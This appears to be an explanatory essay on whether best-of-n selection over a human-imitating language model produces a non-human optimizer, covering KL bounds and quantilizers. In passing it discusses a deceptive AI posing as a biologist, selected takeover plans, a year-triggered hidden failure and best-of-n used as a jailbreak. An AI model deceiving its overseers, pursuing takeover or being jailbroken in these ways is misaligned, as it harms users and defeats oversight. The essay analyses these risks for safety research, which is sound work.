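# Does a human-like generator combined with strong selection make a non-human optimizer?

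## The generate-and-test argument and what its words mean

Generate and test is a method of solving problems in which one process proposes solutions and another checks them. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, gave the method its classic statement in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976). They held that stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of possible solutions, and that solving it means generating something that passes the test. They called this the basic cycle of many AI programs of their day.

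In many current systems the generator is a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of human writing to continue a text as a human writer would, so it mostly proposes what people would propose. According to the generate-and-test argument, a system that draws a great many of these proposals and keeps only the one with the best score can reach solutions that no person would have offered, even though every proposal came from an imitator of people. The main reply is that selection only chooses among what the generator already offers.

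### One round of selection

In the simplest version of the system, a user sets a task and the generator draws n proposals independently. A scorer gives each proposal a number, and the system returns the highest-scoring one and discards the rest. Practitioners call this best-of-n, and n is the budget.

The scorer can be a test suite, a proof checker, the result of a game or another model. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) covers two kinds of model scorer. A reward model outputs a continuous score for a response, while a language model prompted to act as a judge usually gives discrete scores.

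Thorough checking uses a lot of resources, so working systems often score proposals with a less demanding method first. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) analyses this arrangement for tasks such as competitive programming, where the thorough check runs hidden tests. The analysis counts the resources used to generate and score each proposal separately from those used to verify one, and the procedure stops at the first proposal that passes. Before verifying a proposal, the procedure has access only to its score. Whether the text looks like something a person would write therefore affects the choice only if the score reflects it.

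### Imitation training, support and KL divergence

A probability distribution assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to one. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) defines a language model as a probability distribution over strings of text. The probability of a string is the probability of its first word, times the probability of the second word given the first, and so on to a special symbol that marks the end.

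Imitation training sets these probabilities. The model receives the beginning of a text from the training collection and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training then adjusts the model's internal parameters to make the word the human author actually wrote more probable. Repeating this over the whole collection makes human text probable under the model. To produce text, the system picks a next word at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The base distribution is the resulting distribution over complete proposals for a given task, before any selection.

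The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with more than zero probability. For a roll of an ordinary die, the support is one to six, so no number of throws will produce a seven.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far a distribution Q has moved from a distribution P. For each outcome x, one takes the logarithm of Q(x)/P(x), then averages these logarithms using the probabilities in Q:

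D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log [Q(x)/P(x)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. It is measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural. If P gives some output one chance in 1,024 and Q returns that output every time, the divergence of Q from P is 10 bits. If Q gives any probability to an output outside the support of P, the divergence is infinite. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* uses this quantity to measure how far best-of-n moves a model's output from the base distribution.

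### Why every long text is improbable

A long output is not atypical just because the generator gives it a low probability, since the generator gives a low probability to all long texts. Suppose a model assigns a probability of one half to each word of a 300-word answer. The answer would be very predictable, but that exact string of words would still have a probability of about one in 10^90.

Meister and colleagues explain the point with a biased coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. In 100 flips, the most likely exact sequence is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. Yet anyone who saw 100 heads would be astonished, because there are about 10^28 sequences with 60 heads, and one of them turns up about 8 percent of the time. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) uses the same coin and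 describes the sequences people expect as those that carry a near-average amount of information, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability. Language models show the same effect. Meister and colleagues cite machine-translation experiments by Stahlberg and Byrne in which the most probable output was usually the empty string.

So it is useful to describe the coin flips by how many heads came up, and a text by its properties, such as which algorithm a program uses, which lemma a proof rests on, or which steps a plan contains. A solution is typical if its properties are common among human solutions to the same task, and atypical, or strange, if they are rare. Whoever judges a solution has to choose which properties to compare, and should do so before seeing the output, because a long enough search will find something unusual in almost any text.

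### The argument

With "strange" understood in this way, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The generator gives some share of its proposals to strange solutions.
2. The scorer ranks proposals by their results and takes no account of how familiar they look.
3. Strange solutions are over-represented among the proposals with top scores.
4. Therefore, when the budget is large, the proposal that the system keeps tends to be both strange and highly optimized.

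Much depends on how over-represented strange proposals are among the top scorers, as an invented example shows. Suppose a generator makes 100,000 proposals for a programming task, and 1 percent of them are strange. One in ten strange proposals reaches the top score, compared with one in a thousand familiar ones. The top group then contains 100 strange proposals and 99 familiar ones, so a random pick from it is strange about half the time, even though only 1 percent of all proposals are strange.

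Now suppose that strange proposals reach the top score only as often as familiar ones, once in a thousand. The top group then contains one strange proposal and 99 familiar ones, so the strange share is 1 percent, the same as before selection. Selection is no weaker, since a random pick from the top group lies about 10 bits from the base distribution, compared with about 9 bits in the original case. KL divergence therefore measures how far selection has moved the output, but not in which direction. Whether hard selection leads towards strangeness depends on whether strange methods do better at the task. That depends on the particular task and scorer, so a general argument can't settle it.

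### Three replies

One reply is that selection only reweights, since best-of-n can return only outputs the generator produced. This is true, but it doesn't refute any of the premises, because reweighting can make a rare output the usual result. In the example above, selection raised the share of strange work from 1 percent to 50 percent without changing any of the proposals. Scott Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* illustrates the general effect with numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One such number exceeds 4 about three times in 100,000, but the largest of a million almost certainly does.

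A stronger reply is that selection cannot exceed what the generator can express. Dughmi and colleagues build this into their set-up: they assume that the generator gives correct answers a probability above zero, because otherwise no procedure of this kind can succeed. Their cost formula extends the point to probabilities that are merely tiny. If a system verifies only proposals above some score, its expected cost is

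(c₁ + c₂q) / s

where c₁ is the price of generating and scoring a proposal, c₂ the price of verifying one, q the share of proposals above the cut-off, and s the chance that a proposal is both above the cut-off and correct. If s falls from one in a thousand to one in a billion and q stays the same, the cost rises a million-fold. A solution can lie inside the support and still be out of reach for any budget that someone would pay. The 100 percent success rate that Dughmi and colleagues report on competition mathematics and programming likewise covers only those problems for which the sampled pool contained a correct answer.

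A good scorer also can't make up for a generator that never produces the right answer. Newell and Simon remarked that knowing how to test something is not the same as knowing how to construct it, and *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives a clear example. Reward models based on Pythia-1B, a small language model, learned to identify correct Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Their test accuracy was 98 percent or more. Some of these reward models can also serve as generators, but those did not generate a single correct cycle. Best-of-n with such a generator would have had no correct cycle to select, even with an accurate scorer. This reply bears on the premise that the generator gives some probability to strange solutions, and how much it weakens the argument depends on how large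 that probability is.

One can also accept that the generator makes rare proposals but deny that the best of them are strange. The best of 10,000 student essays is probably a very good student essay. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, considers both human and strange results from a model trained on human text. (A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of its base distribution instead of taking the maximum.) The post argues that with a single draw, the model does about what a random good person would do. With many draws, the result could come from a simulated biologist more able than any likely to be alive, from an extremely capable biologist of the kind who probably does exist today, on their best day, or from a simulated deceptive AI that poses as a biologist. The two biologists are improbable but human, so only the deceptive AI would be a strange result. The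 post doesn't estimate how often each would produce the selected result, although the disagreement depends on that ratio. It concludes that the gain from selection is small for the computation it takes, and that larger models with longer training would probably be more competitive.

### Rare, unfamiliar and harmful

Writers on this subject use "atypical" for at least three things: an output that is rare under the generator, an output unlike any human solution, and an output that does harm. They often move from one meaning to the next when arguing about selection, but a rare output can still resemble a human solution, and an output unlike any human solution can be harmless.

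A rare output can still be familiar to people. When a model solves a hard competition problem once in 5,000 attempts, the successful attempt may be exactly the official solution, which people would recognise at once.

An unfamiliar output can be harmless, as the Go program AlphaGo's move 37 was when it surprised professional players in the 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Showing that unfamiliar outputs would be harmful takes a separate argument. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* offers one. This April 2023 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, considers a plan picked at random from all plans that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as fast emulation of a whole human brain on a computer. It argues that most such plans would include gathering resources and removing threats, because those steps help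 with almost any large goal, and that people would be in the way. The argument applies to very ambitious tasks but has little relevance to simple ones, such as a sorting routine. It also assumes that the plan is drawn from all writable plans, weighted by length, whereas a model trained on human writing draws from a very different distribution.

Harmful outputs need not be rare. People write many fraudulent emails and a lot of insecure code, and a faithful imitator will reproduce both in ordinary samples. One commenter on the quantilizer post thought the safety of the training distribution mattered much more than the purely statistical drift caused by selection. Failures that are rare now can also become common later. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* (2025) discusses failures too infrequent for random sampling to reveal, such as a model that behaves normally until it detects that the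 year is 2032. Such a failure is rare in today's tests but may be common in 2032.

### Two meanings of "optimizer"

The word "optimizer" can describe a system's behaviour or its internal workings. A system is an optimizer in the behavioural sense if its outputs are reliably among the few possible ones that score high, whatever happens inside it. It is an optimizer in the internal sense if it contains a search, meaning that it represents a goal, compares options against it, and acts on the comparison.

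The generate-and-test argument needs only the behavioural sense. Best-of-n does search, but only in the way that trying a thousand keys is a search, and the search happens in the loop around the model. The round doesn't change the generator's parameters, so if an engineer removes the scorer, the next proposal comes from the base distribution and is as human-like as before. The reliably high scores come from the combination of generator, scorer and budget.

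To show that the generator is an optimizer in the internal sense, one would need different evidence, namely that it represents an objective, that this objective steers which proposals it makes, and that the steering persists when nobody is scoring them. The generator might have acquired such machinery during imitation training, since predicting what a planner will write may require something like planning. MIRI argues in its essay that a system need not be human to model humans, just as it need not be a cloud to model clouds, and that most ways of imitating people very well would involve a "complex and alien optimization process". The cloud comparison shows that human-like output doesn't prove a human-like interior, but it doesn't establish what is inside any actual model. MIRI also allows that GPT-like systems may never scale to feats such as brain emulation. The generator could also acquire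 this machinery by being retrained on its own winning proposals, because retraining writes the effects of selection into its parameters. A single round of best-of-n leaves the parameters unchanged, however many proposals are sampled.

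## What one round of selection does to the probabilities

The base distribution and the scorer's ranking of the outputs determine exactly how one round of best-of-n changes each output's probability. This is true whether or not the scores are right, but here a higher score always means a better solution, because scoring errors raise separate problems.

### The best-of-n distribution

Suppose that no two proposals have the same score. For a given proposal, let F be the share of the base distribution that scores lower, so a proposal with F = 0.99 beats 99 percent of what the generator makes. The system returns this proposal if it comes up in one of the n draws and the other n − 1 draws all score lower. The draws are independent, so the others all score lower with probability F^(n−1). The proposal could come up in any of the n draws, so selection multiplies its probability by

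n × F^(n−1)

This factor is exact when scores vary continuously. For a finite list of outputs, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the system returns a given output with probability G^n − F^n, where G is the share of the base distribution that scores no higher than that output and F is again the share that scores lower. When each output is rare enough, as with long texts, the two formulas give almost the same answer.

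With 1,000 draws, selection multiplies the probability of the very best proposals by close to 1,000. This factor falls to 1 at about the 99.3rd percentile, so the top 0.7 percent of the base distribution gains probability and supplies 99.9 percent of what the system returns. Proposals below that percentile lose probability, and the system almost never returns one of middling quality.

Since F is never more than 1, the factor is never more than n, so no class of outputs can become more than n times as likely as it was under the generator. We can also show this more directly. The system can return an output from a class only if at least one of the n draws fell in that class, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance for one draw. This argument doesn't depend on how the scorer works, so the limit holds even for a scorer built to favour a particular class.

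### When a rare class becomes the usual result

Suppose that strange solutions make up 0.1 percent of the proposals and always score higher than familiar ones. The system then returns a strange solution whenever at least one is drawn. The probability that 1,000 draws include no strange solution is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 percent, so the system returns one about 63 percent of the time. With 100 draws, it returns one about 10 percent of the time, and with 5,000 draws, more than 99 percent of the time.

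Now suppose that only one proposal in a billion is strange. With 1,000 draws, the chance that the system returns a strange solution is just below one in a million. A 50% chance would take about 700 million draws.

Selection multiplied the probability of the rarer class by almost 1,000 and that of the more common class by only 632, but the rarer class's probability is still negligible. A class that always wins becomes a common result once its share is around 1/n, and it remains rare if its share is far smaller. These are the cases most favourable to strange solutions, because the system returns them less often if they win only sometimes.

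### Selection measured in bits

KL divergence sums up the whole shift in one number. For best-of-n it is the average, over the outputs that the system returns, of the logarithm of the factor n × F^(n−1). That logarithm equals log n + (n − 1) log F, and for the winning proposal log F averages −1/n. The divergence from the base distribution is therefore

log n − (n − 1)/n

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives this derivation as a short integral. The formula gives about 5.9 nats (8.5 bits) for 1,000 draws and about 12.8 nats (18.5 bits) for a million. When the number of draws is large, each doubling adds about one bit, so going from a thousand to a million adds only about ten.

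Several earlier papers treated the formula as an equality for language models in general, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, and the scorer prefers one of them. After a few draws, the system returns the preferred output almost every time. That is a shift of almost one bit, the maximum possible here, but the formula's value keeps growing with n. Beirami and colleagues also tested Gemma 9B, a language model from Google, on prompts that leave little room for variety, such as a request for the capital of France. The formula was already a loose bound at about 20 draws.

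The formula is much more accurate for long and varied texts, provided that the scores differ. If no single output has a probability above δ, the gap between the formula and the true divergence is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For the 300-word answer with a probability of one in 10^90, that gap is negligible for any practical n.

Tied scores also lower the true figure. A test suite that only reports pass or fail gives every passing program the same score. If one program in eight passes, such a scorer can at most remove the other seven, which is a shift of three bits. Once the system nearly always finds a passing program, further draws don't push the result towards the rarer ways of passing.

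The strength of selection can also be measured by the win rate, which is how often the selected output scores higher than a fresh draw from the generator. Beirami and colleagues show that when the output is the best of n proposals, the win rate is at most n/(n + 1). The n proposals and the fresh draw make n + 1 draws from the same generator. Without ties, the fresh draw is the best of them with probability 1/(n + 1), and otherwise the selected output beats it. For 1,000 proposals the limit is 99.9 percent. A high win rate doesn't mean a large improvement, though, because the selected output could win by very little each time.

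### How much better the best proposal is

The size of the improvement depends on how quickly high scores become rare (the tail of the score distribution). If scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), this happens very quickly. The best of 1,000 draws is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is 4.9 above it, so taking a thousand times as many draws adds less than two standard deviations.

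A heavy tail gives a very different result. Suppose the chance of scoring above x is 1/x², so that one proposal in a hundred scores above 10. One proposal in n then scores above the square root of n, which is about 32 for a thousand draws and 1,000 for a million. In general, if the chance of exceeding x falls as x^(−ν), the score that one proposal in n exceeds grows roughly as n^(1/ν). *Whether or Where?* (2026) states this growth rule for heavy-tailed errors in a score, but the same mathematics applies to real differences in quality.

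Mroueh proves a general limit on the improvement. If the scores of the generator's proposals have a sub-Gaussian tail, meaning one that falls off at least as fast as that of some normal distribution, then

average gain in score ≤ √(2σ² × KL)

where σ measures the spread of the scores and KL is the divergence from the base distribution in nats. A later version of the same paper, by Mroueh and Nitsure, states the same square-root bound and the same condition on the tail. For best-of-n one can put log n − (n − 1)/n in place of the divergence. The table compares the resulting limit with what normal scores actually give, and with the heavy-tailed example.

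| Draws | Limit on KL divergence (bits) | Square-root limit on the gain (in units of σ) | Average best of normal scores (standard deviations above the mean) | Level that one in n exceeds when the tail is 1/x² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 8.5 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 18.5 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 1,000 |

The square-root limit applies to every method that moves the output distribution by a given divergence, including reinforcement learning, so a better selection procedure can't exceed it. Mroueh points out that only a generator whose scores have a fatter tail can. For moderately fatter tails, which he calls sub-gamma, the limit gains a term proportional to the divergence itself. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) covers tails between the normal curve and a power law. If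 the chance of exceeding x falls roughly as e^(−x^θ), the limit for best-of-n grows as (log n)^(1/θ). Setting θ = 2 gives the square-root rule, and a smaller θ lets the best score grow faster.

Tails also affect whether the winner is strange. In an invented example, familiar methods have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Strange methods make up 1 percent of proposals and are worse on average, with mean −1, but their scores vary more, with standard deviation 2. About one in 640 proposals scores above 3, and strange methods make up 15 percent of those. They make up about two thirds of proposals above 4 and about 98 percent of those above 5. Strange methods can dominate the top scores even though they usually do worse than familiar ones, because they occasionally work extremely well.

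Hard selection can also make the result more conventional. This happens if the scores of familiar methods have the wider spread, perhaps because people have refined some of those methods over many years. Finding out which case holds would require measuring the scores of both kinds of proposal far into the upper tail, because comparing averages can give the wrong answer.

### The reweighting reply at its strongest

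Counting bits greatly strengthens the reply that selection only reweights. In the 300-word answer where each word has a probability of one half, the generator's random choices amount to 300 bits. Choosing the best of 1,000 such answers contributes at most 8.5 bits, less than 3 percent of the total. The generator supplies the rest, including the vocabulary, the grammar, the order of the points and the background assumptions.

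Changing the character of a whole text by selection takes a number of draws that grows exponentially with the text's length. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares best-of-n with the distribution that reinforcement learning aims for under a fixed limit on KL divergence. For a text of m words (strictly, tokens, the word pieces that a language model works with) and a limit of δ nats per word, the two distributions are close for long texts when n = e^(mδ). With a limit of only 0.1 nats per word, a 300-word text requires e^30 draws, or about ten trillion.

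Selection also doesn't change how common a property is if the property is statistically independent of the score. A scorer that checks only whether a program gives the right output doesn't change how often the comments contain jokes, unless programs with jokes are more or less likely to be correct. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* provides some experimental support. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch trained a model to imitate the results of best-of-n, and it achieved high win rates while the aspects of its text that the score didn't target changed very little. They also prove that best-of-n gives essentially the best possible win rate for a given KL divergence from the base distribution, so no method with the same win rate could change that distribution much less.

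All this is good evidence that a selected text will still look human in most respects. It doesn't show that the text is human in the respect that matters, because the few bits of selection don't have to be spread evenly. Suppose each proposal is a sequence of 200 fair coin flips. If the score is the number of heads, the best of 1,000 sequences has about 61 percent heads, so selection makes each flip only somewhat more likely to be heads. If the score instead depends only on whether eight particular flips all land heads, the same budget of 1,000 sequences will include at least one that does so 98 percent of the time. Selection then almost always fixes those eight flips and leaves the other 192 as random as before.

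Real texts have properties like those eight flips. The choice of algorithm in a program, or of whom to deceive in a plan, may take only a few words to state and still determine the value of everything after it. If one plan in 500 rests on a certain idea, about nine bits are enough to put that idea in every selected plan. Selection could do this without changing the plans' style, so a reader who judged by style would notice nothing. Beirami and colleagues warn that best-of-n with an adversarial score is an effective way to jailbreak a model, which means getting it to produce material that its developers trained it to refuse. The divergence can be small, but the attacker cares only about whether the model complies.

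Counting bits strictly limits how many independent things a round of selection can decide, but not how important those things are. The reply that selection only reweights what the generator already proposes offers little reassurance if the generator proposes the important strange idea once in a thousand attempts. If it proposes the idea only once in 10^30 attempts, the reply is decisive for a single round. Selection over many rounds, where each starts from earlier winners, needs a separate calculation.

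### Quantilizers

One round of selection can make any output at most n times likelier, and this limit suggests a way to make selection safer. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, developed it in a 2016 workshop paper on quantilizers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The score directs it towards useful outcomes, and the base distribution, which might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them, keeps it near safe and predictable ones.

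A quantilizer with fraction q ranks all possible outputs by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones, up to a total probability of q under the generator. It then samples one of these in proportion to the generator's probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the generator, and as q approaches 0 it converges to returning the highest-scoring output the generator can produce.

Taylor's main result puts an upper bound on the harm that the score doesn't measure. Let D(a) be the probability of output a under the base distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) the unmeasured harm it causes. The proof doesn't require knowing c(a), and it takes three steps.

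1. The quantilizer keeps a total probability of q and scales it up to 1. No output therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.
2. If hidden costs are never negative, multiplying both sides by c(a) gives Q(a)c(a) ≤ D(a)c(a)/q for every output.
3. Adding up over all outputs shows that the quantilizer's average hidden cost is at most 1/q times the generator's.

On average, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10 percent therefore does at most 10 times as much hidden harm as the generator, and one that picks from the top 1 percent does at most 100 times as much. Best-of-n has the same kind of guarantee, since it makes no output more than n times as likely. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends best-of-n as a simpler method that is almost as good.

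The two methods also differ slightly in divergence and win rate. Beirami and colleagues analyse a procedure that keeps drawing until a proposal reaches a set score. If a share q of the base distribution reaches that score, the procedure's output has exactly the same distribution as a quantilizer's. It takes 1/q draws on average, its divergence is log(1/q), and its win rate is 1 − q/2 when scores don't tie. With q = 1/1,000, the divergence is about 10 bits and the win rate is 99.95 percent, compared with 8.5 bits and 99.9 percent for the best of 1,000. Both methods guarantee that expected harm is at most 1,000 times that of the base distribution.

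Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee when all one knows about the hidden harm is that it is never negative and that its average under the generator is small. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the theorem. It holds because, if a strategy makes some output more than 1/q times as likely as the generator does, all the hidden harm might come from that output. If a strategy uses an output that the generator would never produce, the generator's record gives no information about that output's harm, which could be unlimited. An ordinary maximizer takes this risk to an extreme because it puts all its probability on a single output.

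### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee limits expected harm to 1/q times the generator's own average, so it is weak if that average is high. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objected that the guarantee disappears if the hidden harm of an action has no upper bound. Jermyn, who wrote the post, agreed and doubted that useful bounds exist. The proof needs a bound only on the average harm, but a rare, extremely harmful output can raise that average a lot and still be missed in testing. If one output in a billion does a trillion units of harm, it adds 1,000 units to the average, and someone who tested a million samples would have only about one chance in a thousand of seeing it.

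The second step of the proof also fails if some outputs have hidden benefits. Suppose people who do a job usually leave things a little better in ways the score doesn't count, and this makes up for rare disasters. The hidden harms and benefits of the generator's outputs then average out to nearly zero, but a quantilizer might keep the disasters and discard the benefits. Carey extended the theorem to cover hidden benefits up to a known size, with a correspondingly weaker guarantee. He showed that if neither the hidden harms nor the hidden benefits have a limit, only plain imitation has any guarantee. If the harms have a limit and the benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or maximizing, never from a quantilizer in between.

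Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the score was a deliberately poor substitute for the real aim. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but the score rewarded it for leaning forwards. Conventional reinforcement learning produced a robot that leaned over and fell. Carey trained the quantilizers to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations, and they did better than the reinforcement learner on all three tasks.

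The quantilizers had less success against plain imitation. On the hopping task, the quantilizer that copied the top 1 percent of demonstrations clearly beat a system that copied all of them. On the other two tasks, a car between two hills and a pinball game, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. Pinball was the only task of the three that met the theorem's conditions, so the theorem didn't predict where the method would help. Carey notes that practice can depart from theory because the quantilizer learns from only a sample of demonstrations and copies them imperfectly.

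Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes ten decisions, a particular sequence of choices can become up to ten billion times as likely as under the generator. MIRI reports that Taylor had already found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* later developed a version for sequences of decisions, assuming that the costs at different steps are independent.

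People disagree about how practical quantilizers are. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes them as more of a theoretical tool than a design someone could build. Commenters on *Explained simply quantilizers* reply that a language model, a scorer and repeated sampling are enough to build an approximate one today, although one commenter expects it to perform too poorly to be worth using.

### Whether selection can add power without adding danger

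Jermyn argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its generator to the extent that it is more powerful. When a language model continues a prompt in which a good person describes how they intend to carry out a task, a single sample is very unlikely to contain a plan for taking over the world. It is just as unlikely to solve an open problem in quantum chemistry, because good people rarely write either. If selection is strong enough to produce the chemistry solution, we can no longer assume that a takeover plan is very unlikely.

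Jermyn names two dangers that grow as q shrinks. The first is that the system simulates more and more capable people. A very able biologist with good intentions may invent something that makes engineered pandemics easier, and an even more able one may do so more effectively. Jermyn points out that this danger comes with making people more capable in general and isn't specific to AI. It can also arise without selection, for example if the prompt asks for an extremely capable person. The second danger is the deceptive AI in a biologist's role, which is more likely to turn up as the sampling reaches less probable authors. He says he doesn't know how to avoid this.

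The factor 1/q supports only part of this argument. It is the most by which the average hidden cost can grow, so a smaller q always weakens the guarantee. But the actual danger depends on how often harmful outputs get top scores. Suppose one output in a million is harmful and q = 1/1,000. A quantilizer then returns a harmful output once in a thousand uses if all the harmful outputs are in the top group, but only once in a million if they are no more common there than elsewhere. If careless or malicious plans usually fail at the task, selection makes harm rarer than under the generator alone. Jermyn's trade-off therefore applies to what one can guarantee without knowing what is in the top group, and someone who could inspect that group might do better.

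MIRI's summary mentions a variant that Taylor called targeted impact, in which the designers require the quantilizer to have a low impact only in a restricted domain they specify. According to the summary, this may allow a disproportionate share of the benefits of maximization without a proportionate rise in the downsides. Jermyn discusses the same part of Taylor's paper and says he couldn't follow where the improvement comes from.

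One commenter on his post thinks that the comparison with the generator misses the purpose of the proposal. The commenter sees quantilizers as a safer alternative to systems that don't start from human behaviour at all, for tasks where the human distribution is trustworthy and light selection is enough, rather than as a way to make an imitator safer. This defence fits the mathematics well, because the factor is only 10 when q = 0.1. It gives little support for selecting the best of a million proposals, where the corresponding factor is a million and any assurance has to come from knowing what the generator proposes as rarely as once in a million samples.

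## What an imitation-trained generator can propose

People who reply that selection cannot exceed what the generator can express may mean that the generator gives some solution a probability of zero, or one too small to matter. Selection cannot find such a solution. They may also mean that nobody has ever written the solution, so a model trained on human writing could not have learned it. But a solution that nobody has written can consist of ordinary steps in a new order, and the generator may then propose it quite often.

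### Zero and negligible probabilities

A language model almost never gives a text a probability of exactly zero. At each step, it computes a number for every word in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities with an exponential function, which is always positive. Any text that fits the vocabulary and the length limit is therefore in the model's support.

Probabilities of exactly zero usually come from the sampling settings. Many systems use top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable next words until their probabilities add up to at least p, and drops the rest. With p = 0.9, a word with a probability of 0.92 becomes the only option, and every text that continues differently at that point becomes impossible. An engineer can make those texts possible again by changing the setting.

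The reply is much stronger for solutions so improbable that no feasible number of draws would be likely to produce one. But it is hard to know which solutions are that improbable. The fact that no person has written a solution is poor evidence that the generator would hardly ever write it.

### Familiar steps in a new order

A common beginner's method for sorting a list compares each item with every item after it and swaps the two if they are in the wrong order. The following program uses the same parts. Here a is the list, n is its length, and the last line swaps two items.

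```
for i in range(n):
    for j in range(n):
        if a[i] < a[j]:
            a[i], a[j] = a[j], a[i]
```

The usual version starts the inner loop just after position i and swaps when a[i] is larger than a[j]. This one runs the inner loop over the whole list and swaps when a[i] is smaller. It sorts the list from smallest to largest, although it looks like a mistake or like a program that sorts downwards. The first pass of the outer loop brings the largest item to the front. Each later pass inserts the next item in its proper place among the items before it and moves the largest item one position along. The list 3, 1, 2 stays as it is in the first pass, becomes 1, 3, 2 in the second and 1, 2, 3 in the third.

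Programmers know this program now, but suppose the training text didn't contain it. Its probability would still be the product of the probabilities of its lines, as it is for a string of single words, even if nobody had written the whole program before. In an invented example, half of the generator's sorting programs begin with this outer loop, one in 20 of those continue with a second loop over the whole list, and one in 10 of those compare the items in this direction. If the swap then almost always follows, the program has a probability of about one in 400, and 1,000 draws have about a 92 percent chance of including it.

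This program is strange in the relevant sense because few human sorting programs work this way. A scorer that checks only whether the list ends up sorted would not favour it, but one that rewards short correct programs would rank it above the usual version, whose second line is slightly longer.

The example is favourable because only two of its lines involve an unusual choice. A solution that requires 30 unusual choices, each with a probability of one in ten, has a probability of one in 10^30, and in that case the reply succeeds. The choices also depend on each other. In human code, a second loop over the whole list often belongs to a program that compares all pairs of items, so a model that has written this line may continue with that more familiar program. To judge whether a new solution is within reach, one has to estimate how many of its steps are unlikely given the steps before them,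 and how unlikely each is, since its overall novelty doesn't determine its probability.

### One model, many authors

A language model learns from very many authors. When a prompt leaves open who is writing, the model's prediction works roughly like an average over the possible authors, with more weight on those who fit the prompt better. If one author has weight w, this average gives any text at least w times the probability that the author would give it. If that weight is one in a thousand, the text is at most a thousand times (about 10 bits) less likely under the average than under that author. The generator has a wider range than any individual because it can propose what any of these authors would propose and can also combine what they know, for example by applying a chemist's method to a scheduling problem.

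Writers on AI disagree about whether to call such models imitators or predictors, and the choice affects what they expect the models to propose. Those who insist on "predictor" point out that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the two primes. The author only had to multiply the primes, but the model reads the product first and has to factor it to predict them, which is extremely hard. The results section of a scientific paper, or a paragraph that took its author a week to revise, can also be harder to predict than to write. Training continues to reward better predictions after the model has passed the skill of every author, so the training objective does not limit the model to human ability.

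The usual answer is that rewarding a skill doesn't guarantee that the model will acquire it. A network of fixed size can do only a limited amount of computation before each word, and it may memorise a list of primes or fail to predict it. Better prediction also doesn't always lead to better proposals. If people make a certain error in 30 percent of cases, a perfect predictor gives it a probability of 30 percent, so about 30 percent of its samples contain the error.

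Both sides have a point, because "predictor" describes the training task and "imitator" describes what the samples look like. In situations that the training text covers well, a perfect predictor's samples follow the human distribution exactly. They can still go beyond what an unaided person could do on request. For example, a model that had learned to factor would propose the correct primes when given only their product, although the person who wrote the original page could not have found them from the product alone. When a prompt describes a situation that nobody has written about, the samples have no human distribution to follow.

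Samples can also leave the human distribution by accident. A model writing chess commentary might wrongly state that White has captured the queen, then continue from a position that chess books don't describe. Such drift makes the generator's output more varied than the human text it was trained on, but not better.

Calling a model a "predictor" also explains little about how it arrives at a proposal. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post, argues that people who stress next-word prediction confuse levels of description. At the level where a language model predicts the next word, a human brain predicts the next piece of sensory data, and we don't conclude from this that people can't think.

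### How preference training can narrow the range

Most public chatbots have had further training after imitation. Developers ask people which of several answers they like better, train a reward model on these judgements, and then adjust the generator so that its answers get higher rewards. A penalty on the KL divergence from the imitation-trained model usually limits the change. For a penalty of strength β, the distribution that best balances the reward r against the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

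(probability before preference training) × e^(r/β)

If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by three times β, the higher-reward answer becomes about 20 times as likely as the other. When β is small, even a slight average preference can almost eliminate an answer that many people would have liked. Answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so the range of answers narrows only to the extent that their rewards differ.

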